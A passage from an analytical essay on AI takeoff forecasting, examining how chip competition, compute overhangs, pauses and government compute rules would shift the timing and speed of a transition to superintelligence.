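| Later start: chips and software both fall a year behind | Month 12 | 18 months | Month 30 |
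| Slower climb: half the research compute throughout | Month 0 | 22.1 months | Month 22 |
| Later but steeper climb: software falls a year behind while chips keep accumulating | Month 12 | 11.2 months | Month 23 |

In the last case, the lab starts a year later with four times as many chips as it would have had, so it makes up nearly seven of the twelve months it lost. People may prefer either the earlier start or the later, shorter takeoff, depending on when they think the danger is greatest.

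The effect of competition on a takeoff depends on whether the resources it diverts can be used for AI research later. Wafers made into phone processors can't be, so competition from phone makers tends to delay the start of a takeoff or slow its climb. Competition from a lab's own customers can lead to a steeper climb, because the lab can later move the chips that served them to research.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* helps to explain why. In the model, takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, which a lab can reach through more spending or more efficient hardware or software. A lab that gets there mainly by buying chips has more software improvements left to find and more chips on which to run AI researchers. In one simulation, using up the room for extra spending three times faster before takeoff raised the maximum speed of takeoff from 24 to 52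 orders of magnitude a year. The parameters are partly arbitrary, so only the direction is informative. By the same argument, a lab short of chips would reach takeoff later, with better software and fewer easy gains left, and would then improve more slowly.

The takeoff's starting date is far more uncertain than any of these delays. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

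### Compute overhang

The steeper climb depends on a compute overhang, meaning computing power that exists but isn't yet used for AI research and could be moved to it quickly. The most accessible part is the compute a lab uses to serve its own customers. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, customers and other uses.

In Gan's baseline, customers use 45% of the lab's compute. If the lab gave all of it to research, the takeoff would shrink from 18 months to 14.6. A lab that had lost half its chips to competitors could do the same and still finish in 18.3 months, though it would have no revenue from customers during that time. Anthropic might gain less from doing this. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that paying customers took at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending.

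The switch could also come partway through. Suppose a lab has half the baseline research compute for the first year, then moves the chips serving its customers to research. It would make up the whole delay in the next six months and finish at almost exactly 18 months.

No single lab controls most of the world's AI compute. Suppose a lab with 10% of it, half used for research, gained control of half the world's AI compute and used all of that for research. Its research compute would rise tenfold, and its takeoff would last about 8 months. A private lab would struggle to do this because most of those chips are under long-term contracts. A government could override the contracts, and AI Futures Project mentions the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president direct private industry, as one way to change how much compute a company has.

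Governments could also create an overhang. AI Futures Project proposes that, once AI can automate coding, labs should have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on published safety research. It assumes that the safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so capability research would in effect have 10%. An 18-month takeoff would then last 28 months by Gan's equations. But if the government dropped the rule after a year, the lab could return half its compute to capability research and finish nine months later. Without the rule, the lab would have taken almost twelve months to make the same progress, because it would have had fewer chips when it reached that stage.

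A longer pause would leave more unused compute. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind a paused leader and decides to catch up in secret. Catching up would take 12 months if the follower began at the start of the pause, but 5.7 months if it began two years later, because its compute would have kept growing.

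Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if such a deal collapsed, the stockpiled compute could cause a much faster takeoff than if there had been no deal. The stockpile could even enable a software-driven takeoff that a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented. The paper adds that algorithms could accumulate too, since companies would keep discovering ones that the deal forbade them to use.

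### Would progress really catch up?

How fast AI would improve once chips became available again depends on what else happens while they are used elsewhere. *Cruxes for overhang* compares two extremes. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a lab that resumes after a pause soon returns to where it would have been. In the other, the lab resumes at its old rate and never recovers the lost time. The truth is probably in between. Labs learn from each training run how to do a larger one, so a lab that skips several sizes will waste some of its new compute. A paused lab also misses the help that better models would have given its researchers.

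*Against argument from overhang risk* objects that a pause in training large models would reduce demand for everything that goes into AI. Companies would invest less in chip design and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Many steps to better AI also must happen in sequence, so working through the overhang might take nearly as long as ordinary progress would have.

Some of the essay's readers replied that chip makers have other customers, and that businesses would continue to buy computing for existing models. One estimated that after a three-year pause, better hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets would together allow the largest training run to jump about 32,000-fold in effective size. That estimate assumes progress in all three would continue at roughly its usual pace, which the essay disputes.

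The history of other technologies offers little support for a rapid catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* concluded that there were none, though in the discussion that followed it allows for a partial one in land speed records, which didn't last. But few technologies depend on an input that improves as steadily as chips do, so the absence of examples is weak evidence about AI.

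The objection about falling demand is weaker when the chips are serving customers, because those customers pay for the chips and the next generation, and the lab keeps learning how to run large clusters. This kind of overhang, which exists today, would therefore be easier to use than one that built up while a government kept chips idle.

### When software is not enough

Rival industries have little time to affect a software-only takeoff, but they have more if software progress stalls partway. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) produces both outcomes. In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best human researchers to superintelligence within months, because better judgement about which experiments to run speeds up progress without more compute. In others, the acceleration fades, and AI doesn't reach superintelligence until more chips are available.

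If the lab needs 100 times as much compute, the increase Burtsev assumed between AGI and superintelligence, it would have to wait 3.3 years with compute growing fourfold a year, 4.8 years at 2.6-fold and 7.8 years at 1.8-fold. Growth of 1.8-fold rather than 2.6-fold adds three years here, compared with three months in Gan's 18-month takeoff.

AI might shorten the wait by designing chips and running factories. The AI Futures Project's model leaves this out. Eli Lifland's version of the model gives a 43% chance that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in less than three years, but Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, raises this to 60% by judgement. One of his main reasons is that automated hardware research and production could make a substantial difference within a year, despite having longer lead times than software. Takeoffs that depend on this automation would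 be the most exposed to shortages of factory equipment and power.

Competition could delay a takeoff even more if robots have to build the factories. In Gan's model, a rival that takes a constant share of the chips delays the takeoff by a limited amount. But when machines make more machines, a rival that takes a constant share of their output reduces the growth rate itself. Suppose robots and factories would double in number every year if AI companies could reinvest everything they made. If other buyers took half the output, doubling would take two years, and a 100-fold expansion would take 13 years instead of less than seven.

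Robots also need motors, batteries and copper, which car makers and grid operators buy in large quantities. Materials and parts probably make up a much larger share of a robot's cost than electricity does of a data centre's, so outbidding car makers for motors would noticeably raise the cost of each robot.
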